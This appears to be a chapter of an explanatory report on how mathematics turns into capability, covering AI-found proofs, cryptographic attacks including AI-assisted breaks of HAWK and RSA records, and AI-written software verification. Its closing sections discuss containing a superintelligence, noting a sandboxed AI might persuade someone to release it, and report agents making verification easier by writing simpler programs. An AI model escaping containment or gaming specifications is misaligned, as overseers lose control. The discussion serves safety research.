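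On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. Two organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after several independent programs had checked it, in a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But no human yet fully understands the proof, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its Prize* (2026).

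### Whether any of it has become technology

Nobody has yet pointed to a device, drug or industrial process that depends on one of these theorems, and experts don't expect the most famous ones to lead to any soon. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, called the proof "a very important milestone" in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. But he doubted that it would change how physicists work, since they already trusted the theory. The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis also has very little effect on everyday computing, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

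Settling a famous mathematical question can add almost no technological capability, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. In 1976, Gary Miller described a test for prime numbers that never errs if a generalized form of the hypothesis is true. Alpöge says his proof covers this form too, though the certificate covers only the classical one. Miller's test could need about a million rounds for a 1,024-bit number. Engineers have long used a version by Michael Rabin that picks its rounds at random. Each round misses a non-prime at most one time in four, so 40 rounds leave a chance of error below 1 in 10^24. Even if the generalized proof holds, it only removes this negligible chance of error and gives engineers no new way of finding primes.

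New methods and ideas may matter more than answers. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the Navier–Stokes equations could lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. But NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Maynard, who found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page proof. Useful mathematics has usually spread as concepts, such as finite fields or curved space, that engineers and physicists could apply to problems the inventors had never considered. According to 72news.ru's summary of a Financial Times article (2026), Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people built.

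In the same article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him some technical difficulties in his own research, although he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof. So people can build on a theorem without following its proof, as engineers often do. This makes machine-made theorems a little more likely to find uses even if their proofs stay unreadable.

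It is far too early to call the lack of products a failure. If one theorem in 10,000 found a striking use, 372 families of results would have only about a 4 percent chance of including one, even after decades. Machines could change this by producing far more theorems, but only if those theorems were about as likely to be useful as the ones people publish. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering, and mentions new results in coding theory and lattice cryptography, two areas close to practical use.

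The best evidence that a new result matters to technology would be a product that stops working, or works measurably worse, when engineers replace that result with the best older method. AlphaEvolve's savings at Google are close to this, but they came from a search for better programs rather than from theorems that someone later found a use for. Machines may help most when an engineer already knows what is missing. Ellis's three-year wait and Reed and Solomon's eight-year wait might then shrink to days. A civilization that could get mathematics on demand would also need fewer theorems proved in advance.

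For theorems proved in advance, researchers could repeat the patent study on machine-written papers and compare them with human papers from the same field and year. They would also need to know what the machines tried and failed to prove. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. That list would show whether the model succeeds as often on engineers' questions as on others.

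## Mathematical discoveries that break codes

Code-breaking is the clearest case of a theorem giving people a new capability. Most theorems that found a use were applied only once the necessary equipment existed or a suitable problem arose, but codebreakers usually have both already. The encrypted messages exist, an ordinary computer can often run the attack, and anyone can copy the program for free. Someone who finds a fast way to break a widely used code can therefore start reading messages almost at once, with little or nothing to build.

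### Problems that people only believe to be hard

Public-key codes have computational security, meaning that they protect messages only while no one has a fast enough method of attack. Anyone who can find the two primes behind an RSA key can read the messages encrypted with it. People trust RSA because mathematicians have searched for decades without finding a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers, though nobody has proved that no such method exists.

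Cryptographers need one-way functions, which a computer can calculate quickly but can't feasibly reverse. Formally, someone picks a random string x of n bits and gives a program only the output f(x). The program succeeds if it finds any input with that output. The function is one-way if every polynomial-time program, including those that make random choices, has a probability of success that eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c as n grows. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, but nobody has proved that any one-way function exists.

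If P equals NP, there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Suppose an attacker has f(x), where x is n bits long, and asks whether some input beginning with 0 gives this output. This question is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed input, so a fast algorithm could answer it if P equals NP. If the answer is no, the input must begin with 1. The attacker then asks the same question about the second bit, and has a complete input after n questions.

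A proof that P differs from NP would not make codes safe, because it would show only that some NP problems have hard cases, while a code needs nearly every randomly chosen key to be hard to break. Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five worlds that we might be living in.

| World | What is true there | Codes with short keys |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something just as useful | None |
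| Heuristica | NP problems have hard cases, but typical cases are easy | None |
| Pessiland | Typical cases can be hard, but there are no one-way functions | None |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Ciphers for people who already share a key, and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | All of these, and secret messages between strangers |

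Andrews's lecture notes *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2011) describe Algorithmica as a paradise with no secrets. In Pessiland, people get neither fast solutions nor codes. Computational Complexity's *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) explains that people there can easily create hard problems but not ones whose solutions they know, which codes require because the owner of a key has to know the solution.

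Nobody knows which world we live in. A proof that P differs from NP would rule out little more than Algorithmica, and even Algorithmica might be harmless in practice if the fastest algorithm took n^100 steps. Proving RSA safe would require a lower bound for factoring that covers typical keys, which is far beyond what theorists can prove now.

Some codes are more exposed to mathematical discoveries than others. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on his blog Cryptography Engineering, Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green argues that designers of shared-key ciphers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. A public-key code can't be messy, because its owner must have a secret way to reverse it. People have found only a handful of mathematical structures that allow this, and Green thinks too few people have studied them for anyone to be sure that no good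 attacks remain to be found.

### SIKE, broken in an hour

SIKE was a public-key method that its designers hoped would withstand quantum computers. Its underlying protocol, SIDH, dates from 2011, according to conference slides by Castryck and Decru (2023). On 5 July 2022, SIKE reached the fourth round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Castryck and Decru broke it less than four weeks later.

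The secret in SIKE was a map from one elliptic curve to another. Finding the map from the two curves alone seemed extremely hard, but for the method to work, each user also had to publish where the secret map sent certain points. In 1997 Ernst Kani had proved a theorem about when a two-dimensional surface made by gluing two elliptic curves together splits into two curves again under a further map. Castryck and Decru saw that they could use this theorem and the published points to test a guess at a small piece of the secret. The surface split if the guess was right and almost certainly didn't if it was wrong. They could confirm the secret one piece at a time instead of guessing it whole.

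Before Castryck and Decru published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, the best general attack took about the fourth root of p steps, where p is a large prime that sets the size of the system. For the smallest proposed version, where p has 434 bits, that is about 2^108, or 3 × 10^32, steps. Their program took about an hour for that version on a single processor core. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, put the time for the largest version at about 20 hours and said the program solved a $50,000 Microsoft challenge in under five minutes.

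Kani's theorem had been in print for 25 years and SIDH had been public for 11, but the attack required someone who knew about both. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* reports that a second team found such an attack independently, although one of its members had worked with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project. The break did almost no practical harm, because SIKE was still a candidate. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on some web traffic in 2019, but only in combination with an older method that the attack doesn't break.

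### Shor's algorithm and the shrinking machine

In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast way to factor numbers on a quantum computer. It relies on a pattern in remainders. If we divide the powers of 5 by 33, the remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has length 10. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 23, and 23^2 − 1 = 22 × 24 is a multiple of 33. So 22 and 24 share the factors 11 and 3 with 33, respectively. For a number with hundreds of digits, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can work on all the exponents at once and make the possible answers interfere, so that a measurement reveals the cycle's length.

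Using the theorem to break codes requires a quantum computer, and more than thirty years later, none can factor numbers of the size people use. But mathematicians have greatly reduced the size of the machine it would take. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key, a common size, would take eight hours on 20 million noisy qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. It assumed that the qubits sit on a flat grid and fail about once in every thousand operations. With the same hardware assumptions, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) estimated that fewer than a million qubits could break the key in less than a week.

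Part of this saving comes from doing more operations on fewer qubits. With error-free qubits, the 2019 method would need about 6,200 of them and 2.6 billion of the most resource-intensive basic operations. The 2025 method needs about 1,400 qubits and 6.5 billion such operations. Gidney also found a denser way to store idle qubits, which helps because most of the physical qubits in such a machine only correct errors.

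Estimates for other kinds of hardware are lower still. Ivezic's *Alice & Bob* (2026) reports that the company Alice & Bob estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 22,593 qubits and three days. Its design uses "cat qubits", which suppress one of the two main types of error. Fierce Network's *Q-Day just got closer* reports that the startup Oratomic estimates that a neutral-atom machine could break either this key or P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve code, with as few as 10,000 qubits. Neutral-atom machines work much more slowly than superconducting ones, so the qubit counts aren't directly comparable. Both estimates come from companies with an interest in quantum computing, and no machine yet performs as they assume.

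*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026), by a team led by Google researchers, estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break the elliptic-curve code behind Bitcoin in minutes. The researchers had published their earlier circuits for attacking RSA, but they withheld these because people who find a security flaw normally give others time to fix it before revealing the details. They also worried that an estimate without evidence would look unscientific, so they published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a claim is true without revealing why. The proof shows that they have a circuit of a stated size that correctly adds points on Bitcoin's curve, the key step in the attack, for most inputs. It does not show how many physical qubits that circuit would need, so readers have to judge that part of the estimate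 for themselves.

### Chen's withdrawn claim

Because of Shor's algorithm, NIST chose new standards that mostly rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, an attacker has to find the grid point closest to some other point. In April 2024, a few months before NIST published the standards, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a fast quantum algorithm for some problems of this kind. It couldn't break the standards, but cryptographers feared that an improved version would. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error that Chen couldn't fix, and he withdrew the claim.

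Nobody could have settled this by running the algorithm, because no existing quantum computer can run it. Anyone could check the SIKE attack by watching it recover a key. With a quantum attack, people may be frightened by a false claim or doubt a true one until experts have checked the reasoning.

### AI systems as codebreakers

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering. A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a symmetry in HAWK's lattices that experts had missed in two years of review. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), the attack cut the work of recovering a key for the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million, and HAWK's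 designers then withdrew the scheme. The recovery took 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026).

The model worked for about 60 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the work cost roughly $100,000 and that the human researchers mostly managed the project and checked the results. Green points out that the attack, like the one on SIKE, combined well-known tools and needed no new mathematics. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different route.

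Mythos made much less progress against AES, the standard shared-key cipher. AES scrambles data in at least 10 rounds, and the model sped up an attack on a 7-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, which would take more than 90,000 times the age of the universe at a billion messages a second. This fits Green's view that messy ciphers are safer than public-key codes.

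Attacks on RSA have improved too. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor a record 896-bit number. By the usual formula for the best known method, a 2,048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November Google DeepMind's agents and human cryptographers made attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper, but 2,048-bit keys remain secure.

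On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, the kind behind the NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, assessed the attack in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). As the size n of each structured component grows, the attack time grows only about as fast as n raised to a multiple of log n, which is far slower than expected. But the standards keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components, so this advantage hardly applies to them. The panel estimated that breaking even their smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

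It expects the attack to improve, but nobody knows whether improvements will affect the standards. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the result "a limited signal" that structured lattices may have weaknesses. The company's other papers increased its confidence in lattices without that structure. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Lean has checked the proofs, but that only AI models have compared the formal statements with the papers.

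The panel also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. They use OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which was only five weeks old. The attacks are impractical, but an abstract theorem has rarely been used in an attack so quickly.

As of early December 2026, no AI system is publicly known to have used mathematics to break a widely used code. Companies choose which results to publish, so their successes are hard to interpret. The panel has asked them to report what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. A long list of failed attempts on AES or ML-KEM would be better evidence of safety than anyone has now.

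### A code that no theorem can break

Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that one kind of code, the one-time pad, is safe from any amount of computing power and mathematical knowledge. This kind of security is called information-theoretic. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once.

Each letter has a number, from A = 0 to Z = 25. To encrypt the message SELL (18, 4, 11, 11) with the random key FUJQ (5, 20, 9, 16), the sender adds them letter by letter, subtracting 26 when a sum passes 25, and gets 23, 24, 20, 1, which is XYUB. The receiver subtracts the key to recover SELL. An eavesdropper who tries every key will eventually try FUJQ and see SELL. But the key QKJY turns XYUB into HOLD, and every other four-letter message also has exactly one key that produces it.

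There are 26^4 = 456,976 keys, all equally likely. Suppose the eavesdropper thought beforehand that the message was SELL with probability 0.7 and HOLD with probability 0.3. The chance of seeing XYUB is 1/456,976 in either case, so the probabilities are still 0.7 and 0.3 afterwards. The intercepted text gives no information beyond its length, so a faster computer doesn't help.

Shannon also proved that this protection requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. If there were only 100,000 possible keys, XYUB could decrypt to at most 100,000 messages, and the eavesdropper could rule out all the others. Reusing a key also breaks the guarantee, because subtracting one encrypted message from the other cancels the key. In the 1940s, American codebreakers read some of the Soviet Union's secret messages because its suppliers had printed some pad pages twice.

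The pad hides a message but doesn't protect it from changes. Someone who knows that XYUB means SELL can replace it with MIUT, which the receiver will decrypt as HOLD. In 1981 Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter described a remedy whose security is also unconditional. In its simplest form, the message is a number m, and the two parties share two secret random numbers, a and b. The sender attaches a tag, which is the remainder of am + b after division by a large prime p. A forger who has seen one message and its tag can't work out a, because every value of a fits with some b. For a different message, each value of a gives a different tag, so the forger can only guess, with a 1 in p chance of being right.

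Authentication needs much less key than secrecy does. With a p of 128 bits and a slightly longer formula, the parties can keep the same a and use a fresh b for each message. Authenticating a one-gigabyte file then uses up 16 bytes of key, while hiding it takes a gigabyte. A forger's chance of success is below 1 in 10^30.

Storage is now cheap enough that two people who meet could exchange a terabyte of random digits, enough for many lifetimes of text messages. Delivery is harder, because every pair of users needs its own pad and 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs. Strangers on the internet share no pad, and public-key codes exist to solve this problem. Quantum key distribution can deliver keys with protection based on physics, but it needs special equipment and a way for each side to verify the other's identity. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition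 on track* reports that a recent demonstration by NEC and IBM Japan still relied on ML-DSA to verify identity.

### What remains at risk

Messages that someone has already recorded are the most exposed. Cloudflare describes attackers who store encrypted traffic today to decrypt it once they can. No upgrade can protect a copy they already have, so anything sent under RSA alone stays at risk for as long as its contents matter. A broken signature scheme does less lasting damage, because a forger has to act while people still accept the old signatures.

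Future messages are easier to protect because people can change codes. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies must protect the key exchange in their most important systems against quantum computers by the end of 2030 and their signatures by the end of 2031. The review panel still recommends this change, and advises combining codes that rest on different mathematics so that an attacker would have to break all of them. Signatures have a good fallback because they exist even in Minicrypt, and the lattice attack doesn't affect signatures built only from scrambling functions called hashes. Nobody knows an equally safe way for strangers to agree on a secret key, so key exchange will remain exposed to each new discovery unless someone proves a lower bound that covers typical keys.

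Code-breaking is not an endless source of new capabilities. A practical fast algorithm for 3-SAT would break every public-key code and every short-key cipher at once, leaving none for later theorems to break. Without such an algorithm, people create new targets whenever they adopt codes that nobody has proved secure. But breaking them lets an attacker do what spies could do long before computers, which is read or forge messages. The attacker can do this to new messages only until the victims change codes.

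## Whether a civilization can prove its own software safe

Attackers often get past encryption by exploiting a mistake in the surrounding software instead of breaking the encryption itself. Mathematicians can prove that a particular program never makes a particular kind of mistake, though they can't yet prove that factoring is hard. A proof about a program covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. A civilization that proved all its software safe would shut out most of these attacks and could let powerful machines run with less supervision. People who think a civilization can't do this usually cite Rice's theorem.

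### Rice's theorem

In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly answer, for every program, a yes-or-no question about what the program computes. The theorem applies to questions that depend only on the output, if any, that a program gives for each input, and whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

Suppose, for example, that a checker could always tell whether a program returns the square of its input. We could then use it to find out whether any program `a` stops on any input `i`, by writing this small program:

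```
def t(n):
    a(i)
    return n * n
```

The program `t` takes a number `n`, runs the program `a` on the input `i`, ignores the result, and then returns the square of `n`. If `a` runs forever on `i`, `t` never returns anything, so `t` computes squares exactly when `a` stops on `i`. A checker that could always tell whether a program computes squares would therefore solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so the checker can't exist.

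The proof works for any other property if we replace the last line with a program that has the property. This assumes that a program that never returns anything lacks the property. If it has the property, we can apply the argument to the opposite property.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover every question about a program. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that two programs can compute the same function while differing in speed or memory use, and the theorem doesn't cover such differences. Some questions about them are still decidable. For example, we can decide whether a Turing machine stops within 1,000 steps on every input, because it can read only the first 1,000 or so symbols in that time, which leaves finitely many cases to try. But deciding whether a program ever reaches its last line is as hard as deciding whether it halts, and nearly the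 same argument as for `t` shows that it is undecidable.

### Ways round the theorem

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that always finishes, is always right and handles every program. Engineers can do without such an algorithm.

A civilization can prove properties of individual programs, just as mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given formal system. For example, if ZFC is consistent, a certain 215-state Turing machine never halts, but ZFC can't prove that it runs forever. Logicians designed that machine to have this property, though, and engineers can choose to write programs they understand.

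Engineers can also use a restricted language in which every program stops, for example one where each loop must state in advance how many times it will repeat. Such a language always leaves out some function that an always-finishing program could compute, by the diagonal argument about lists of programs. It also doesn't make every question decidable, as this program shows:

```
def u(n):
    run a(i) for n steps
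    if it has stopped: return 0
    return n * n
```

The program `u` always finishes, but it returns the right square for every `n` only if `a` never stops on `i`. Deciding whether `u` computes squares is therefore still as hard as the halting problem. The question becomes decidable if the inputs are also limited to a finite set, because a computer can try them all, but this usually takes too long.

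Finally, engineers can use a checker that sometimes rejects a safe program but never passes an unsafe one. Many programming languages have one built in. A compiler may reject a program that adds a number to a piece of text, even if that line would never run. When a safety property is undecidable, any such checker that always finishes must reject infinitely many safe programs. If it rejected only finitely many, we could add them to a list of exceptions and get a perfect checker, which is impossible. Mathematicians can therefore go on improving checkers forever, but a programmer whose safe program is rejected can often rewrite it in a form that passes.

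### What people have verified, and at what cost

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel with roughly 10,000 lines of C. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls what all the other programs can do. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), seL4's proof shows that the whole C implementation meets its formal specification, and so never crashes or does anything the C language leaves undefined. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) explains that the proof works in layers, connecting an abstract description of the kernel to a more detailed, executable one and then to the C code. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes later proofs that covered the compiled program, the rules about which programs may access what, and the flow of information between programs.

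In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues estimated that the original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. Of these, 11 were specific to seL4, and the rest went into tools that others could reuse. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines.

CompCert, a verified compiler that Xavier Leroy began in the 2000s, translates C into machine instructions. A proof for each stage of the translation shows that the result behaves as the original program did. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. After about six years of processor time on CompCert, they had found no errors in its verified part, though they found some in unverified parts. This is good evidence that proofs prevent mistakes that testing would otherwise have to find.

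### Proofs written by machines

Until recently, the work of writing proofs kept verified software rare. AI systems have started to change that, because they can make thousands of bad attempts and a proof checker will accept only a valid proof, whoever wrote it.

The first large tests used short programs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could write code and prove that it met a formal specification. Success rates ranged from 27 percent in Lean to 82 percent in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically. The tasks typically needed fewer than 100 lines. They also differed between languages, which made the rates hard to compare, so *AlgoVeri* (2026) used the same 77 classical algorithms in three languages. Success rates were 40.3 percent in Dafny, 24.7 percent in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 7.8 percent in Lean.

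The 2025 benchmark paper describes a rise in the success rate from 68 to 96 percent in just over a year on an older Dafny test, in which models fill in missing parts of a proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96 percent includes every task that at least one of several models solved. The best single model reached about 89 percent.

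Real software has many files, and a proof in one may depend on facts proved in another. *KVerus* (May 2026) reported a system that solved 183 of 359 Rust proof tasks of this kind, or 51 percent. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan and Kan, July 2026) reported that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had proved all 318 theorems in a library. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of them.

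*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, in which agents must write both the code and the proofs for whole projects. Its 43 projects contain 2,705 specifications, and an agent gets credit for a project only if it proves every specification in it. The best agent completed 27 projects, and there were ten that no agent completed. Agents sometimes made the job easier by writing a simpler program that met the same specification. On the harder projects, their changes to the code tended to break proofs elsewhere.

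The largest result so far came in the autumn of 2026, when Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* verified xv6, a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines that MIT wrote for teaching. The kernel runs on several processor cores at once, which makes proofs much harder because the cores can interfere with one another at any moment. The proof is about the bytes the computer runs, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, and it also covers power failures at any instant.

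The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. AI agents helped write the 1.6 million lines of proof, about 240 for each line of the xv6 kernel. The Rocq proof checker verified the proof, so the researchers didn't have to inspect it. The two researchers laid out the overall plan and worked closely on the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it.

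The effort needed for proof is clearly falling fast, though the comparison with seL4's 20 person-years isn't exact, since Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on methods that earlier teams had to invent. Most of the world's software is still far beyond these methods. The Linux kernel, for example, has about 40 million lines, roughly 6,000 times as many as xv6.

### Whether a superintelligence can be contained

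Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no algorithm can reliably keep a machine far more intelligent than people from doing harm. Their proof resembles that of Rice's theorem. They imagine a program that runs some Turing machine on some input and then harms people. The program does harm exactly when the Turing machine stops, so an algorithm that could always recognize harmful programs would solve the halting problem.

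To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any program and that its input, the state of the world, can be arbitrarily complex. They accept that methods with a small chance of error may still work, but they dismiss formal verification because it works only for highly restricted classes of programs. A superintelligence, they argue, would use a general-purpose programming language and take in data from the whole world.

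The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to understand the system they are building, not every possible program. They could also design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any computation, but people don't choose computations at random.

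CSER's suggestion might make a machine less useful, since much of an AI programmer's value comes from writing and running new programs. A simpler objection to the impossibility argument is that it rules out only a perfect filter. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as a strategy that blocks a machine when there is reason to predict harm *and allows it to act otherwise*. The theorem doesn't forbid a filter that blocks everything harmful along with some harmless actions, like a compiler that rejects some safe programs.

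Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that no program a user runs in xv6's sandbox, a mode that restricts what the program can do, can corrupt the kernel or change any file that the user hasn't already opened for it. The proof holds whatever the program does, so nobody has to predict its behaviour. But the program can still print anything on the screen, which would be dangerous if it were a superintelligence, since it might persuade someone to let it out.

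*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that always stop. An ordinary neural network always finishes because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If its input has a fixed length, one could in principle test every input, but even 1,000 bits allow about 10^301 cases, far too many to test in practice. The preprint version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a method that requires less computation. A second program, the judge, examines each output before anyone sees it, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless standard one. The combined system then satisfies the judge by design.

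An AI agent that runs a network repeatedly may never stop, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest that checking should take something like 2^80 steps at most. A million computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would still need about 38 years to run that many. They accept that a decidable question may still be impractical to answer, and they leave open how to write a judge that captures what people want.

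Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this helps only with one fixed machine. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds on every possible finite configuration of hardware. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that if a system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe version will have a safe successor. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety.

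That conclusion is too strong, because his theorem assumes a way of rewriting that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. If every new version must instead keep Melo's judge and the mechanism that replaces rejected outputs, the system could change its behaviour endlessly and still satisfy the judge. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI system must itself be a general AI system, so each supervisor would need another. But checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so a simple checker can supervise a much more capable prover, as Rocq did for the agents that worked on xv6.

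Stephen Wolfram reaches a similar conclusion from computational irreducibility, claiming that an irreducible system can always surprise us. He is probably right about the details of such a system's behaviour, but a safety proof only needs to rule out certain events. For example, Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010 after its starting row. If that pattern were the only dangerous event, Rule 110 would be safe, however surprising the rest of its behaviour.

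The undecidability arguments therefore show that nobody can safely accept an arbitrary machine and rely on an algorithm to determine afterwards whether it is dangerous, but not that powerful machines are impossible to contain. In an earlier version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues (2016) observed that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They doubted that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and the objections to their proof don't remove that doubt.

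### Trusting a successor

A civilization that keeps improving its software will eventually want new programs to check whether software is safe. Ideally it would prove that anything the new checker approves is safe. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 shows why this is difficult.

Let F be a formal system that contains arithmetic, and let X be any statement. If F proves "if there is a proof of X in F, then X is true", then F already proves X. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

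- Suppose F proves "if there is a proof of X in F, then X is true". Add "X is false" to F as an axiom.
- The enlarged system proves that there is no proof of X in F.
- It also proves that a contradiction in the enlarged system would give a proof of X in F. It therefore proves its own consistency.
- By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So adding "X is false" to F leads to a contradiction, which means that F proves X.

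Suppose a machine reasons in F and wants to build a successor that acts whenever it finds a proof in F that the action is safe. To approve the successor in advance, the first machine would have to prove, for each possible action, that if the successor finds such a proof, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions it can already prove safe. It therefore can't give the successor the general trust that would make it worth building.

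The machine can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. If F is ordinary arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, F can prove that arithmetic is right whenever it certifies that something will never fail. But the successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and gave two constructions, which Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) summarizes. Each produces an endless series of machines in which every machine can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of strength. Weaver proposes letting the second machine think but not act, or limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

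Other proposals change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself in this way, and offers two replacements. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own future judgements. It is far too slow to use. All these remedies remain theoretical. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor is more intelligent than its builder and the builder may not fully understand its own goals.

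Löb's theorem prevents blanket approval in advance, but a civilization can get round much of this limit by keeping one fixed checker and demanding a separate proof for each new program. It then doesn't matter how clever or trusted the proof's author is. This method is slower, and it can't help with decisions that have no proof.

We still have to trust the fixed checker to some extent. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used Rocq to verify a checker for Rocq proofs. Because of Gödel's theorem, they had to assume a basic property of Rocq's logic that implies its consistency. This assumption is modest, because consistency is all we need to rely on a proof that a program never fails.

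### What a proof leaves out

A much larger risk is that the proof is correct but proves the wrong thing. Suppose we ask for a program that sorts a list, and specify only that each item in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. We also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Machines can catch some of these errors. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that their sample code was wrong. This exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. But such proofs cannot expose a consistent specification that doesn't match what people meant.

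Even careful specifications cover less than people may assume. The main theorem about xv6 is that if someone types a command such as `echo hello world`, the computer will print only the right answer or one of certain error messages. A computer that never prints anything would also satisfy the theorem, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that one can run xv6 and see that it responds. They didn't prove that one program can't leak information to another.

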